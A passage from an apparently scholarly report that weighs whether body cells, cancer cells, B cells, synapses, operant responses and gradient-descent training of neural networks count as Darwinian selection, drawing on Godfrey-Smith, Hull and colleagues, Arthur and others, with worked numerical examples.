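Sterelny also doubted that intrinsic character should be a separate item on the list. A deep, safe pond is not an intrinsic property of a beaver, yet beavers with better dams presumably left more offspring, and the dams became elaborate. In his reply, Godfrey-Smith discussed other examples. A rat may learn its food preferences from its mother, but he considers the preferences intrinsic once the rat has them. In some birds, each partner in a courtship display may know only how to respond to the other's last move. He treats such a display as the joint product of two sets of responses, much like the acacia and its ants.

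One could defend S in a similar way for beavers, since a beaver's tendency to build well is intrinsic even if its dam is not, but Sterelny's alternative seems simpler. He suggests that the test should be whether parents and offspring resemble each other because of their own makeup. A possum's location resembles its mother's because of where it was born, while a beaver's dam resembles its parents' dam largely because of how beavers build. This explains why dams could become elaborate and locations could not, without treating the dam as part of the beaver.

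Sterelny also conjectured that, in practice, high-fidelity inheritance always depends on replication. Even human culture, which people can pass on without literal copying, relies on mental abilities that evolved through the replication of genes. If he is right, replicators matter more than Godfrey-Smith suggests because they are the usual means of achieving a high H, but a population that achieved it in another way would still count as Darwinian.

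### Dennett on information, agents and persistence

The philosopher Daniel Dennett welcomed the grading but thought Godfrey-Smith was wrong to avoid describing reproduction in terms of information. He imagined a couple, Herb and Alice, who have a child by computer. A program shuffles their DNA sequences as the body does when it makes eggs and sperm, a laboratory builds DNA with the resulting sequence, and doctors implant it in an egg. Dennett concluded that the child is theirs because information passed from them to the child, even though none of their DNA molecules did.

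Godfrey-Smith agreed about the child but for a different reason. He thinks what matters is that structure in the parents causes similar structure in the offspring. People can use a computer to achieve this, but that doesn't make ordinary reproduction information processing. Parents carry information about their offspring in the weak sense that clouds carry information about rain, as nearly all causes do about their effects. His account avoids the problem that prions created for the 2001 definition because it doesn't need a threshold for how much information is enough.

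Dennett also defended the habit of asking who benefits from an evolutionary change, as when biologists describe genes as agents with strategies. Godfrey-Smith objects that this can lead people to expect a selfish beneficiary where there is none. In a model he cites, two different genes each make their bearers produce a useful chemical for their neighbors. Bearers of one gene live next to bearers of the other, so neither gene helps its own copies. Both still spread, because each receives help from the other, while individuals that produce nothing have only one another as neighbors. Explaining this requires only the facts about who helps whom and who reproduces.

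Dennett's proposal to add a scale from reproduction to mere persistence bears more directly on the list of features. Before life began, some chemical networks may have lasted longer or grown larger than others, which could have made new combinations more likely. In his book, Godfrey-Smith accepts that persistence can partly stand in for reproduction but calls it a weaker link to novelty, and Dennett complained that he gave no grounds. One ground is the argument about caterpillars, that when things differ only in how long they last, selection shrinks the population instead of multiplying its best members. Growth is a better case for Dennett, because a growing network provides more material in which something new can happen, even if it never divides.

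### Is the choice of features principled?

Godfrey-Smith chose the five features to pick out the populations in which selection can build complex new things. H, V and C fit this purpose well, and Sterelny notes that biologists already recognized their importance. S fits it too, although Sterelny may explain better than Godfrey-Smith why it matters.

Alpha is the least settled parameter. It is partly meant to determine which individuals belong to a population, and one number can hardly do that. A tree in a large forest competes with its neighbors, and they compete with theirs, but it has almost no effect on a tree a kilometer away. It is therefore unclear whether the forest is one population or many. For this reason, Sterelny regards alpha as a placeholder.

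*Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations* (2022) agrees with Godfrey-Smith that competition for reproduction is a core feature of paradigm populations but is not enough on its own. It adds the biologist Alan Templeton's notion of exchangeability. In one of Templeton's senses, organisms are exchangeable if they have the same basic ecological needs, so that the descendants of one could take the place of another. Desert ants and mice show why this could help. They eat many of the same seeds, so the success of one can reduce the reproduction of the other, but nobody would count them as one population in which ants are a variant of mice.

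Godfrey-Smith's list has a principled aim, but he does not derive it from anything that would show it to be complete. The list omits population size, for example, although Queller points out that adaptation may fail when a population is very small. Godfrey-Smith also gives no rule for weighing one feature against another. A population that scores higher than another on all five features is closer to the paradigm. But if one has more faithful heredity and the other a smoother fitness landscape, the framework can be used to describe the difference but not to decide which is closer to the paradigm.

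## Where do cells, synapses and behaviors rank on his scale?

Godfrey-Smith ranks the ordinary cells of an animal's body low. They form a Darwinian population, as Sterelny's example of a worker ant showed, but selection among them rarely builds anything. Cancer cells rank somewhat higher by the same criteria, and B cells higher still. It is doubtful whether anything reproduces at all among synapses (the connections between nerve cells) or operant responses.

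### Why body cells score low

Body cells produce many mutations. *Individuals* cites an estimate by Austin Burt and Robert Trivers that a human body has about 10¹² cell divisions a day, with about one mutation per billion DNA letters per division. At those rates, each letter of the genome mutates in about a thousand cells every day. But the mutations are scattered among trillions of cells, so most cells differ very little from their neighbors.

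A cell's success also depends mostly on its position. According to Godfrey-Smith, a cell's surroundings send it many signals, control its food supply and interfere with it if it behaves abnormally. In the lining of the gut, for example, stem cells sit at the bottom of tiny pits, and cells pushed out of the pits soon stop dividing and die, however good their genes are. Reproductive differences therefore depend little on intrinsic character, which gives body cells a very low S.

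Even if a cell outgrows its neighbors, its line ends with the body unless the cell belongs to the germ line. In many animals, whether a cell joins the germ line again depends on its position in the early embryo.

Godfrey-Smith's explanation is that multicellular life evolved partly by suppressing competition among cells (de-Darwinization), through the one-cell bottleneck and the separate germ line. The structure of most tissues limits competition further. A few stem cells replace the other cells, which live briefly and divide only a few times, so most new mutations soon disappear. Some biologists think this structure evolved as a defense against cancer.

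### Scoring the cases

*Cancer cells and adaptive explanations* (Germain 2012) compares healthy cells, cancer cells and paradigm populations feature by feature. The first two rows of the table put Germain's plus and minus signs into words. He didn't score competition separately. The ratings in that column and in the last three rows are this report's own, based on applying Godfrey-Smith's criteria to the biological evidence.

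| Case | Reproduction | Heredity (H) | Variation (V) | Smoothness (C) | Competition (α) | Intrinsic character (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary body cells | Clear | High | Low | Fairly high | Low | Very low |
| Cancer cells | Clear | Fairly high | Medium to high | Medium | Medium | Low to medium |
| B cells in affinity maturation | Clear | Fairly high | High, but only in antibody genes | Medium | High within a germinal center | Fairly high |
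| Synapses and groups of neurons | Not established | No score without offspring | High | Uncertain | Medium | Low to medium |
| Operant responses | Doubtful | No score without offspring | High, depending on the schedule | Often high | Medium (for time) | Depends on the schedule |

### Cancer as a test case

Godfrey-Smith sees cancer as a result of Darwinian processes among cells and as a reversal of de-Darwinization. Cancer cells acquire mutations that let them keep dividing despite signals to stop, so their success depends more on their own makeup.

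Germain thinks this is true but overstated. Cancer cells do mutate much more than healthy ones, and that many mutations could in principle ruin heredity. But the least stable tumors tend to be the most aggressive, so the mutations probably don't damage heredity that much. A cell's position still matters a great deal, though. Altering the cells next to healthy tissue can turn that tissue cancerous, and some cancer cells stop behaving like cancer when researchers inject them into an embryo.

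Germain places melanoma, a skin cancer, closer to the paradigm than myeloid leukemia, a blood cancer. In myeloid leukemia, a small number of stem cells keep the disease going, and the other cancer cells can divide only a limited number of times, so a useful mutation in one of those others soon dies out. Melanoma probably has no such structure, so many more of its cells can start lasting lineages.

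He then compares the ranking with what cancer cells have achieved. His standard is accumulation, which he illustrates with the stickleback, a small fish. In the sea, sticklebacks have up to 36 bony plates on each side, but populations that moved into fresh water lost most of them. Researchers traced the difference to four places in the genome, one of which accounts for up to 75 percent of the variation. Each change reduces the plates a little, so selection can spread them one after another until a single fish has all four, a combination that would almost never arise by chance.

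The best-known adaptations of cancer cells, by contrast, are each roughly a single step, which selection then spreads through a tumor. The gene TP53 makes damaged cells stop dividing or self-destruct, and more than half of all tumors have a mutation in it. One mutated copy is often enough to disrupt this safeguard, because its protein interferes with the protein from the normal copy. Cells can become resistant to a drug by losing the molecule it targets, or by switching on pumps that some healthy cells already use to expel poisons. Sensitive tests found mutations that cause resistance to the leukemia drug imatinib in patients before treatment began.

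Germain allows two exceptions. The first is a tumor that survives several drugs in turn and so has accumulated several kinds of resistance. Selection still does less here than in the stickleback, because resistance to the fourth drug doesn't help during treatment with the first. The second is cancers without a stem-cell structure, where the whole set of changes that makes a cell malignant may have accumulated by selection.

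Lean and Plutynski (2015), in *The evolution of failure*, reply that a trait can be an adaptation even if one large mutation produced it, as in some butterflies that mimic other species. They are right, but Germain's claim is about complex adaptations, and he accepts that selection spreads simple ones.

Lean and Plutynski's argument about scale challenges him more. He looks at single cells, but malignancy may be a property of a whole tumor. Suppose a tumor needs three proteins to spread. One line of cells could acquire all three mutations, or three lines could acquire one each and share the products. Tumors also produce new tumors, called metastases, elsewhere in the body. In breast cancer, metastases largely keep the original tumor's pattern of gene activity, which looks like heredity. Lean and Plutynski conclude that selection can act among tumors as well as among the cells inside them.

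Tumors, however, are poor reproducers. Lean and Plutynski stress that a varied mixture of cells helps a tumor spread, but they also note that single cells eventually establish the metastases. One cell can't carry the mixture, so variety has to arise again in the new tumor, although an inherited tendency to mutate would help.

Healthy supporting cells are another difficulty. In one experiment, prostate cells grew into tumors 500 times as large when mixed with supporting cells from a cancer instead of normal ones. Lean and Plutynski reasonably treat tumor and supporting cells as one working unit. But a metastasis recruits many of its supporting cells from its new surroundings, much as a young acacia acquires ants unrelated to those on its parent tree. The combination can be well adapted without reproducing as a unit. Also, few generations of tumors usually form before the patient dies or recovers,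 so selection among tumors has little time to produce adaptations.

A few cancers have escaped this limit. One spreads between dogs during mating, and another spreads between Tasmanian devils when they bite each other's faces. In both cases, living cancer cells pass from animal to animal, so their lines outlast any single host. Germain sets these cancers aside, but they support Godfrey-Smith's account of why ordinary body cells rank low, since a line of body cells that no longer dies with its host becomes much more like a parasite.

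### B cells are better than marginal

In a germinal center, the body encourages competition among cells instead of suppressing it. A cell's success depends largely on the receptor its own genes produce, so S is fairly high, although success also depends on whether the cell happens to meet a helper T cell. Hypermutation supplies variation, and the pause in mutation during rapid division protects heredity. Cells compete strongly within a germinal center but weakly between centers, like possums on separate hills. Hypermutation sometimes damages other genes, and many lymphomas (cancers of white blood cells) arise from B cells that have been through a germinal center.

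B cells also pass Germain's test of accumulation more clearly than most cancers do. An antibody against many strains of HIV may need dozens of mutations, and selection among B cells can accumulate them. Selection therefore explains how such an antibody originated as well as how it became common.

B cells meet all of the basic conditions, whereas marginal cases meet them only partly. But B cells still fall short of the paradigm. Hypermutation acts mainly on the variable regions of the antibody genes, so a line of B cells can evolve a better-fitting antibody but not a new way of life. HIV, which Godfrey-Smith counts as a paradigm case, evolves against B cells inside the same patient. Any of the virus's genes can change, and its descendants can move to another person, while the B cells' improvements are lost when the patient dies.

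### Copying in the brain

Experts disagreed about whether Edelman's theory, in which experience strengthens some groups of neurons more than others, resembles natural selection. Francis Crick, a discoverer of the structure of DNA who later studied the brain, found no worthwhile analogy, while the evolutionary biologist Richard Michod found a close one. Fernando, Szathmáry and Husbands (2012), in *Selectionist and evolutionary approaches to brain function*, trace the dispute to two meanings of "selection".

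The broader meaning comes from George Price, who devised the Price equation. For Price, selection occurs when the amounts of things change in a way related to their properties. He pictured beakers holding solutions of different strengths. If the next set of beakers contains more of the strong solutions and less of the weak ones, selection has occurred, even though no solution has had offspring. Groups of neurons fit this description if the ones that respond best to a signal become more active.

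The narrower meaning comes from the biologist John Maynard Smith, who required that a unit of evolution multiply, that like produce like, and that inheritance be slightly inexact. Fire multiplies but lacks heredity, because the color or heat of a flame depends on what is burning, not on which flame lit it. Groups of neurons do not multiply. Fernando and colleagues therefore accept Edelman's theory as a theory of selection but reject his name for it, "neural Darwinism". Godfrey-Smith is stricter, and wrote in Dennett and colleagues that it is a mistake to treat things that do not reproduce as units of selection.

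The brain also sorts its synapses. During development it forms more than it keeps, and it removes many that contribute little. This is differential persistence without reproduction, so it can keep the best existing connections but does not multiply them.

Fernando and colleagues argue that copying makes a practical difference when a system has to search for a solution. Suppose a brain has 100 candidate circuits for solving a problem, and the best one would improve with a particular change that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring in each round. Strengthening that circuit makes the brain rely on it more, but the other 99 are no closer to the improvement, so it will take about 1,000 rounds on average. If the brain instead copied the best circuit over the other 99, the change could occur in any of the 100, and the improvement would take about 10 rounds. They conclude that search with copying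 is the most powerful kind when good solutions are rare among very many possibilities.

The total number of tries is about the same in both cases, so the time saved depends on testing many variants at once. A brain might be able to do that with ideas or plans, but an animal has to perform actions such as lever presses one after another.

Whether brains copy anything in this way is a separate question. Fernando and colleagues mentioned two earlier proposals that would involve real copying, one for synapses and one for patterns of activity. They also developed their own models, but acknowledged that identifying replicators in the brain remained a challenge. Szilágyi, Zachar and colleagues later presented a more detailed model in *Breeding novel solutions in the brain*. Its networks recall stored patterns with small errors, a selection step picks the best patterns, and other networks then learn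 them. The model makes copying in brains more plausible, but it is not evidence that real brains do it.

When mice learn a new movement, some of the new spines on their neurons (small outgrowths that carry synapses) grow in clusters. This is suggestive, because synapses would have something like offspring if a successful one caused a similar one to grow beside it. But clustering alone doesn't show inheritance, which would require evidence that a new synapse takes on the particular strength or connections of an older one and can pass them on in turn.

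### Operant responses

The same difficulty arises for operant responses, since Grantham objects that one lasting neural structure produces them all. Without parents and offspring, H does not apply. The remaining features still distinguish kinds of learning that a yes-or-no definition would treat alike.

In shaping, the trainer rewards presses for their force, which is a property of the press itself, so S would be high. On a random-interval schedule, a timer controls when food becomes available. S would be low, because success depends largely on when a press occurs, and two identical presses a few seconds apart can have different results. Smoothness is also easy to see in shaping, because the trainer can raise the required force a few grams at a time. If responses did reproduce, shaping would be the best candidate for a process that builds new behavior, while much of what happens on a steady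 interval schedule would only change how common existing responses are.

McDowell's virtual animals avoid the difficulty because their potential behaviors have parents and inherit digits from them. For now, operant responses are marginal at best, but finding such a population in real brains would raise the rank of operant learning considerably.

### What a low rank implies

A low rank mainly affects where to look for an explanation. In a paradigm population, repeated selection explains much of a trait's complexity. In a marginal or minimal one, selection may explain why a trait became common, but something else may explain most of its complexity. In Germain's example of drug-resistant cancer cells, selection explains why cells with active pumps take over a treated tumor, but the pumps work so well because healthy cells already had the genes for them.

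A process that ranks low can still be important. A single mutation that causes drug resistance can kill a patient, whether or not it counts as a complex adaptation.

A process with a low rank can still produce a good fit. A locksmith can cut a key that fits its lock perfectly without breeding a population of keys, and a rat can learn to press a lever efficiently even if nothing in its brain reproduces. The low rank of operant responses is a reason to doubt that selection among responses explains the rat's skill.

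### Where the two accounts disagree

The two accounts are closest on affinity maturation, which meets the 2001 definition and ranks fairly high by Godfrey-Smith's criteria. They also give the same result for Edelman's groups of neurons, which neither replicate nor reproduce.

Hull and colleagues exclude clonal selection from their account of selection because variation does not arise anew in each cycle. By Godfrey-Smith's criteria, however, the multiplying B cells are a Darwinian population from the start, with high heredity and strong competition but little new variation. His account therefore fits immunologists' use of the word "selection".

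Cancer shows that the 2001 definition is also too broad. Cancer cells copy their genes, mutate and compete over many cycles, so a tumor meets the definition about as well as a herd of deer does. The definition does not require the favored changes to build on one another, so it does not distinguish a tumor in which one lucky mutation spreads from a lineage that evolves an eye. Ordinary body cells may also meet it, since mutant cells sometimes outgrow their neighbors in healthy tissue. A ranking is more informative in these cases.

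Heschl (2001), in *Natural selection and metaphors of "selection"*, treats both hypermutation and operant learning as internal rearrangements of an organism rather than true selection. Hull, Langman and Glenn count both as selection. The two rank far apart on Godfrey-Smith's criteria because B cells reproduce and responses probably do not.

For operant learning, though, grading settles little that the 2001 definition left open. Hull and colleagues need to know what one response copies from another, and Godfrey-Smith which response is the other's parent. His standard is easier to meet, since a parent doesn't have to be a replicator, but both accounts still lack the same kind of evidence from the brain.

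## Do weight updates meet Hull, Langman and Glenn's criteria?

Ordinary training by gradient descent does not meet the 2001 definition, because nothing in the network leaves more copies than its rivals. It comes close in other ways, since training repeats many times, each step starts from the result of the last, and the data affect every step. The definition also requires replication, and whether a network has any depends on what one considers to be copied.

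There are four plausible candidates. The first is the whole set of weights, which carries over from one step to the next. The second is the single weight, since weights differ from one another as genes do. The third is the subnetwork, a smaller network made up of some of the full network's connections. The random starting network contains many subnetworks, and training might favor the good ones. The fourth is the network's outputs, which interact with the data much as an animal's responses interact with the world.

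| What might be copied | Replication | Variation | Environmental interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole set of weights | No. Each update overwrites the only set | Over time, but without rivals | The data alter the set instead of favoring some copies over others |
| Single weights | No. Each weight stays at its own connection | Yes, though training needs very little at the start | Indirect, since the loss depends on all the weights together |
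| Subnetworks in the random starting network | No. Training changes them in place | Plenty at the start, with no fresh supply | Shared, since subnetworks overlap |
| Outputs | No. The weights produce each one anew | Yes | Direct, since the loss scores each output |

### Matthen and the Delta Rule

Two of the 2001 commentaries had already compared learning in neural networks with selection. Matthen's discussed the Delta Rule, a training method that Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff published in 1960. It changes each weight by *learning rate × (right answer − output) × input*. The earlier network has one weight of 1, an input of 2 and a right answer of 6, so its output of 2 is 4 too low. With a learning rate of 0.1, the rule adds 0.1 × 4 × 2 = 0.8, and the weight becomes 1.8, as it did under gradient descent. For a network with a single layer of weights, the Delta Rule is gradient descent on the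 squared error, apart from a factor of two in the learning rate.

Matthen called training with the Delta Rule the antithesis of Darwinian selection, because the feedback adjusts the process that produces the output. A potter whose bowls keep coming out too thin could sort them and discard the thin ones, or she could change how she works the clay. The Delta Rule is like changing her technique, since the network produces one output and the rule then alters the weights that produced it.

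His description of the Delta Rule is accurate. The rule fails even the weaker condition that B cells meet, which allows the environment to change the amount of variation but not its direction. In the example, the weight had to rise because the output was too low.

The 2001 definition includes neither condition, however, and doesn't qualify the word "variation". Suppose engineers trained a hundred networks by the Delta Rule and every hour replaced the worst fifty with copies of the best fifty. Matthen could still object that feedback steers the changes within each network, but the networks would replicate, vary and succeed unequally because of how they perform, which is all that Hull and colleagues require. The Delta Rule therefore falls outside their definition because it changes a single network that is never copied, not because feedback steers the changes.

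Outputs fail the criteria for the same reason lever presses do. A network most resembles a rat in reinforcement learning, where it tries varied outputs and a reward makes the successful ones more likely. But the same weights produce all the outputs, so one output is at most a sibling of the next, as Grantham said of presses. Defenders of operant selection can still hope that someone will find copying inside the brain, but engineers wrote the network's training program and can read every step, so no hidden copying remains to be found there.

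### One set of weights, changed many times

Each update replaces the old set of weights with a nearly identical one, so there is inheritance of a sort. A bad set usually gets a larger update than a good one, but every set has exactly one successor, however well it performs. A company may later run thousands of copies of the finished network, but those copies play no part in the updates that trained it.

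Hull, Langman and Glenn's account allows one reading on which gradient descent is selection. They replied to Pepper and Knudsen that a process whose variants occur one at a time still counts as selection, at least as a limiting case. On this reading, each step's weights are a slightly altered copy of the previous step's, so replication and variation occur together at every update, the data supply the interaction, and the cycle repeats thousands of times.

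By that standard, a ball rolling downhill is also selection, and Hull required a general analysis to exclude lead balls on slopes. The ball's position is close to where it was a moment earlier but slightly different, and the slope determines where it goes next. If the ball sinks through thick honey along a sloping surface, so that it keeps no momentum, it follows nearly the same rule as gradient descent, moving downhill at a speed that depends on the slope. An old method of finding square roots would also qualify. It finds the square root of 2 by starting with a guess of 1 and repeatedly averaging the guess with 2 divided by the guess, which gives 1.5, then 1.417, then 1.4142. Each guess comes from the one before and improves on it, but nobody would say that the right answer had reproduced more than the others.

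A defender can't separate weights from balls by saying that only weights carry information, because a ball's position also depends on the slopes it has crossed, and the 2001 definition's notion of information is loose enough to cover both. Hull, Langman and Glenn's allowance for sequential cases may be harmless for animals, where other evidence could still turn up, but for gradient descent it removes the only requirement that excluded anything.

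The allowance might instead cover only processes that try out changes and discard the ones that fail. In random hill climbing, for example, the computer changes the weights at random and keeps the change only if the loss falls. Starting from a weight of 1 in the example above, where the loss is 16, a change of +0.8 lowers the loss to 5.76, so the computer keeps it. A change of −0.8 raises the loss to 31.36, so the computer goes back to 1. Each trial briefly produces two sets of weights, the old and the altered, and only one is kept. Gradient descent never tries the lower weight, because it calculates from the slope that the loss would rise in that direction, and it raises the weight instead.

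Gradient descent also takes much less computation than hill climbing. Even with one weight, about half the changes that hill climbing tries are wasted. With a billion weights, testing a small change to each in turn would take a billion trials for a single step. Gradient descent uses calculus to find all the slopes with about as much computation as a few runs of the network.

Full selection would require copies of the network. Suppose the computer makes four copies of the one-weight network and randomly changes their weights to 0.6, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.4. Their losses are about 23.0, 17.6, 14.4 and 10.2. If it deletes the two worst and copies each of the others once, the average weight rises from 1 to 1.25. This meets the 2001 definition if the cycle continues with new random changes. The average also moves in the same direction as it would under gradient descent. *Direct From Darwin* (2026) describes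 selection in general as a process that computes fitness gradients implicitly and automatically. This description fits the four copies, because unequal survival and copying determine the direction without anyone calculating a slope. Gradient descent calculates the slope first and involves no unequal copying. *Direct From Darwin* treats its own simulations of lineages as literal Darwinian evolution, and distinguishes them from earlier work showing that random mutation of a network's weights approximates gradient descent.

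### Cumulative selection without a population

The case for including gradient descent is stronger if one openly drops the requirement of replication instead of stretching the word. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, does this with conditions that a single thing can meet: its features vary randomly over time, some of its states last longer than others, and how long a state tends to last is similar to how long recent states lasted, so the process has a memory. These conditions reduce to Lewontin's when the thing is a population of reproducing organisms, but the process may produce adaptation in other cases too. Arthur calls the wider category cumulative selection.

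Arthur's main example, adapted from Dawkins, is a lock with 23 wheels, each showing one of 26 letters, which opens on a single phrase. Someone who spins all the wheels at random once a second can expect to wait about 10²⁵ years. A billion locks would shorten the wait only to about 10¹⁶ years. But if each wheel stays in place once it shows the right letter, one lock opens in about a minute and a half. Even if the letters must be found in order from left to right, it takes about ten minutes. Nothing reproduces, and Arthur accepts that the lock doesn't evolve by natural selection in Lewontin's sense.

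The lock example is a good argument that something improbable can be built step by step without a population. The lock is much like random hill climbing, because its wheels show many wrong letters and only the right ones stay.

Arthur then applies the conditions to stochastic gradient descent, the usual form of gradient descent, in which the computer estimates the slope from a random selection of training examples at each step. The updates vary the weights. Weights far from the best values have steep slopes and change quickly, while weights close to the best values change slowly and so persist. The small learning rate keeps each set of weights similar to the last. Arthur includes the example "mostly to stimulate ideas", and it fits the conditions less well than the lock does.

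Weights can persist even if they make a network perform badly. Suppose a network's output is its input multiplied by two weights. If both weights are zero, the output is always zero. Changing either weight alone makes no difference, because the other is still zero. The slope is therefore zero for every training example, so gradient descent never moves the weights and the network stays useless. Arthur's definition of an adaptation, a feature value that makes a state last longer, would include these two zeros. Engineers avoid this case by starting with other values, but in general a small slope means only that small changes to the weights make little difference, which can be true of a bad network as well as a good one.

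Arthur's condition of random variation also leads to an odd distinction. Training meets the condition if each update uses a random half of the examples, but not if it uses all of them, because then nothing about the update is random. Yet both versions reduce the error by changing the weights in much the same direction and for the same reason.

Arthur anticipates the objection that the gradient biases the variation, and compares gradient descent with selective breeding, where people also influence which variants arise. Breeding still satisfies Lewontin's conditions, even though nobody calls it natural selection. The comparison answers the objection that bias alone rules out selection. But a breeder compares the animals in a herd and lets only some of them breed. Gradient descent is more like a breeder with a single cow, who works out how each of the cow's genes affects its milk and edits all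 of them slightly every morning. The cow might end up giving a great deal of milk, but selective breeding would not explain why.

### Random draws of training data

The randomness in stochastic gradient descent might supply what is missing. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) lists several sources of chance in training. The starting weights and the selection of examples are random, and programs may also alter the examples at random or switch off randomly chosen parts of the network. Some graphics software does its arithmetic in an unpredictable way because that is faster, and in the library tested, preventing this slowed the operations by about 15 percent. Two runs of the same program can therefore produce different networks, but whether training meets the 2001 definition depends on whether chance produces rivals within a single run.

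Take a network with one weight and two training examples. Both inputs are 1, but the right answers are 2 and 4, so the best compromise is a weight of 3. Suppose the weight is now 1 and the learning rate is 0.1. If the computer draws the example with the answer 2, the slope of the squared error is −2 and the weight becomes 1.2. If it draws the other, the slope is −6 and the weight becomes 1.6. The computer makes only one of these updates and never compares the two possible weights, so the random draw adds noise to a single path without creating weights that compete.

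Engineers sometimes spread a large training job over many chips, each with its own copy of the weights and its own share of the data. The copies are therefore exposed to different parts of the environment, but in the standard method the chips average their slopes and every copy gets the same update. In the example, one chip would calculate a slope of −2 and the other −6, and both copies would move to 1.4. Because the copies stay identical, neither is selected over the other.

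Random draws can still favor some weights over others, and this is the best evidence for Arthur's view. At a weight of 3, the average slope is zero, so gradient descent on both examples together would stop there. Gradient descent on one random example at a time would keep going, because one example moves the weight to 2.8 and the other to 3.2. A larger network may also have settings at which the slope is zero for every example separately, and once it reaches one of those, no draw can move it. Over a long run, the weights will therefore tend to spend more time at settings that suit all the examples than at settings where the slopes merely cancel out. The noise creates a difference in persistence, and here the more persistent weights are also better. But this is persistence in a single thing, as if one piece of ice were knocked around Saturn until it reached a calm orbit. The 2001 definition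 has to exclude it, as it excludes Saturn's rings.

*Evolution-Inspired Sample Competition for Deep Neural Network Optimization* (2026) likens the gradient to selective pressure, because both push a system toward better states. But it points out that the examples in ordinary training don't compete, so training can't prioritize the fitter ones or keep common patterns from swamping rare ones. It proposes a method that adds natural selection among the examples, which are pictures rather than weights. Giving one picture more influence may well change what a network learns, but the network still has only one set of weights.

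### Single weights and Burgos's simulation

Individual weights might compete with each other even if the whole set has no competitors. A network has a huge number of weights with different values, and training increases some and decreases others. José Burgos, who studies conditioning with neural network models, considered this possibility in the other 2001 commentary. He treated neurons as the interactors and the strengths of the connections between them as the replicators. He then simulated conditioning over 300 trials and found that the network could learn without any initial variation among its weights.

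Burgos's result would be very strange if learning worked by selecting among weights, since selection needs differences to act on. But differences can arise during learning even if the weights start out equal, and the 2001 definition requires variation in every cycle rather than initial variation. The result therefore doesn't settle the matter alone, though it does show that learning need not consist of picking the best of the initial weights.

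Burgos also called change at a single synapse Lamarckian, because experience alters the synapse and the synapse keeps the alteration. If anything, the label makes a synapse seem more like an evolving thing than it is. In the traditional picture of Lamarck's theory, a giraffe stretches its neck and then has calves with longer necks. A strengthened synapse has no offspring to inherit the change. The same synapse persists, so the change is transformational, like the aging of a star.

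Burgos's kind of model changes its connections in response to a reward signal, so his result does not automatically carry over to gradient descent, where some initial difference between units does matter. Suppose two units in the middle of a network have identical incoming and outgoing weights. They produce the same value for every input, and their weights have the same gradients, so they get identical updates. They remain duplicates however long training continues, and the network can do no more than it could with one of them. If all the units in each layer start out identical, most of them add nothing to what the network can do.

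*Beyond Signal Propagation* (2020) tested how much difference between units is needed for training to work. Almost all the network's weights started at zero, arranged so that the units in a layer had identical features. Training failed when every source of randomness was removed, with an accuracy of about 25 percent. With a little noise, such as the unpredictable arithmetic of a graphics chip, the same network matched the accuracy of one that started with the usual random weights, though it typically needed a few more passes through the training data.

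Burgos's conclusion therefore needs a small correction for networks of this sort. They may need some variation, but a trace is enough, and it can come from rounding errors. These tiny differences keep the units from being duplicates, so the gradient can move them apart and each can take on a different task. The differences are too small to provide a stock of good and bad candidates, and the useful patterns in the finished network come almost entirely from the updates.

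A simpler reason why single weights aren't replicators is that training doesn't copy a successful weight to another connection. A network with a million weights before training normally has a million afterwards, each in its own place. A useful weight of 0.5 doesn't make its neighbors become 0.5. Some networks for recognizing images do use the same small set of weights at every position in a picture, so that they process an edge the same way wherever it appears. But the designer fixes the number of positions in advance, and a good set of weights isn't used at more positions than a bad one.

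A weight's growth does not meet the 2001 definition, because growth is not replication. It might fit Darden and Cain's looser outline if growing larger counted as success. But size is a poor measure of success, since a network often works better because a particular weight has shrunk to nearly zero.

### Subnetworks in the starting network

Larger parts of a network are better candidates because they can do things that a single weight can't, such as detect a curve in a picture. In 2019 Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin found evidence that some of these parts happen to start with random weights that help them learn. They trained a network, removed the connections whose weights had ended up smallest, reset the remaining weights to their original random values and trained again. The reduced networks were often less than a fifth of the original size, yet they learned about as well. The same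 reduced networks did worse when the researchers gave them new random weights.

One possible explanation for why a large network works is that it contains so many subnetworks that a few are bound to be promising, and training finds them. Erden (2025) gives a general version of this idea in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*. In this account, the random starting weights supply abundant variation, and gradient descent is the selective force, strengthening patterns of weights that reduce the error and weakening the others until the network settles. Erden uses this to explain why networks with far more weights than they seem to need can learn so much.

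Erden's account doesn't meet Hull and colleagues' definition of selection, by Erden's own description. Erden acknowledges that the cycle of variation and selection isn't iterative, since training can't generate new variation on top of what has already succeeded. Random draws of data don't solve this, because in Erden's view they only make the direction of selection fluctuate a little. Hull and colleagues excluded this kind of "big-bang" diversification in the immune system, and an ordinary network is a weaker example of it, because a good subnetwork doesn't multiply as a B cell that fits an antigen does. In Nanay's terms, training would be one-step selection at best.

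It is also hard to say what counts as one subnetwork. A network with only 20 connections has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, subnetworks, because each connection can be either in or out. Each connection belongs to half of them, so an update that strengthens it changes more than half a million subnetworks at once, including many useless ones. Subnetworks therefore differ from deer in a herd, which affect one another but have separate bodies.

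The evidence for lucky subnetworks also supports Erden's view less than it first appears to. Frankle and Carbin themselves removed the connections after training had finished, and then had to train what was left. The lucky starting values made the subnetwork easier to train, but they didn't make it good at the task without training. In later work on larger networks, Frankle and colleagues found that resetting the weights to their initial values often didn't work. They had to reset them to values from shortly after training began, which suggests that the updates had already produced part of what was valuable. The network in *Beyond Signal Propagation* reached normal accuracy even though almost all its weights started at zero, so a rich supply of different subnetworks can't be necessary.

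A 2020 experiment by Vivek Ramanujan and colleagues fits the idea of sorting much better. They left the random weights of a large network unchanged and searched only for which connections to keep. They found a subnetwork that could recognize photographs about as well as a somewhat smaller network trained in the usual way. The final network was present at the start, and the search picked it out. Like any sieve, this procedure can only keep or discard what is already there. Ordinary training is different because it changes the weights.

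Arthur would not call such a sieve cumulative selection either. Arthur excludes a cylinder with finer and finer meshes, through which only the smallest beads reach the bottom, because it filters a fixed stock without generating variation. Erden's account of gradient descent has the same structure, with the random starting weights as the beads. So although both papers compare training to selection, Arthur's conditions rule out Erden's reason for doing so. Arthur instead relies on variation that arises at each update, but this is difficult to reconcile with the fact that every update replaces the only set of weights.

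## Do networks in training form a Darwinian population?

An ordinary run of gradient descent trains a single network that leaves no offspring, so it is not even a marginal Darwinian population. Some other training methods keep several networks and copy the better ones over the worse ones, and people also copy, modify and release finished networks. These cases come closer to Godfrey-Smith's clear examples of Darwinian populations.

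The table rates each case on his five features. The ratings are rough judgments based on how each process works, since nobody has measured these features in networks.

| Case | Reproduction | Heredity (H) | Variation (V) | Smoothness (C) | Competition (α) | Intrinsic character (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
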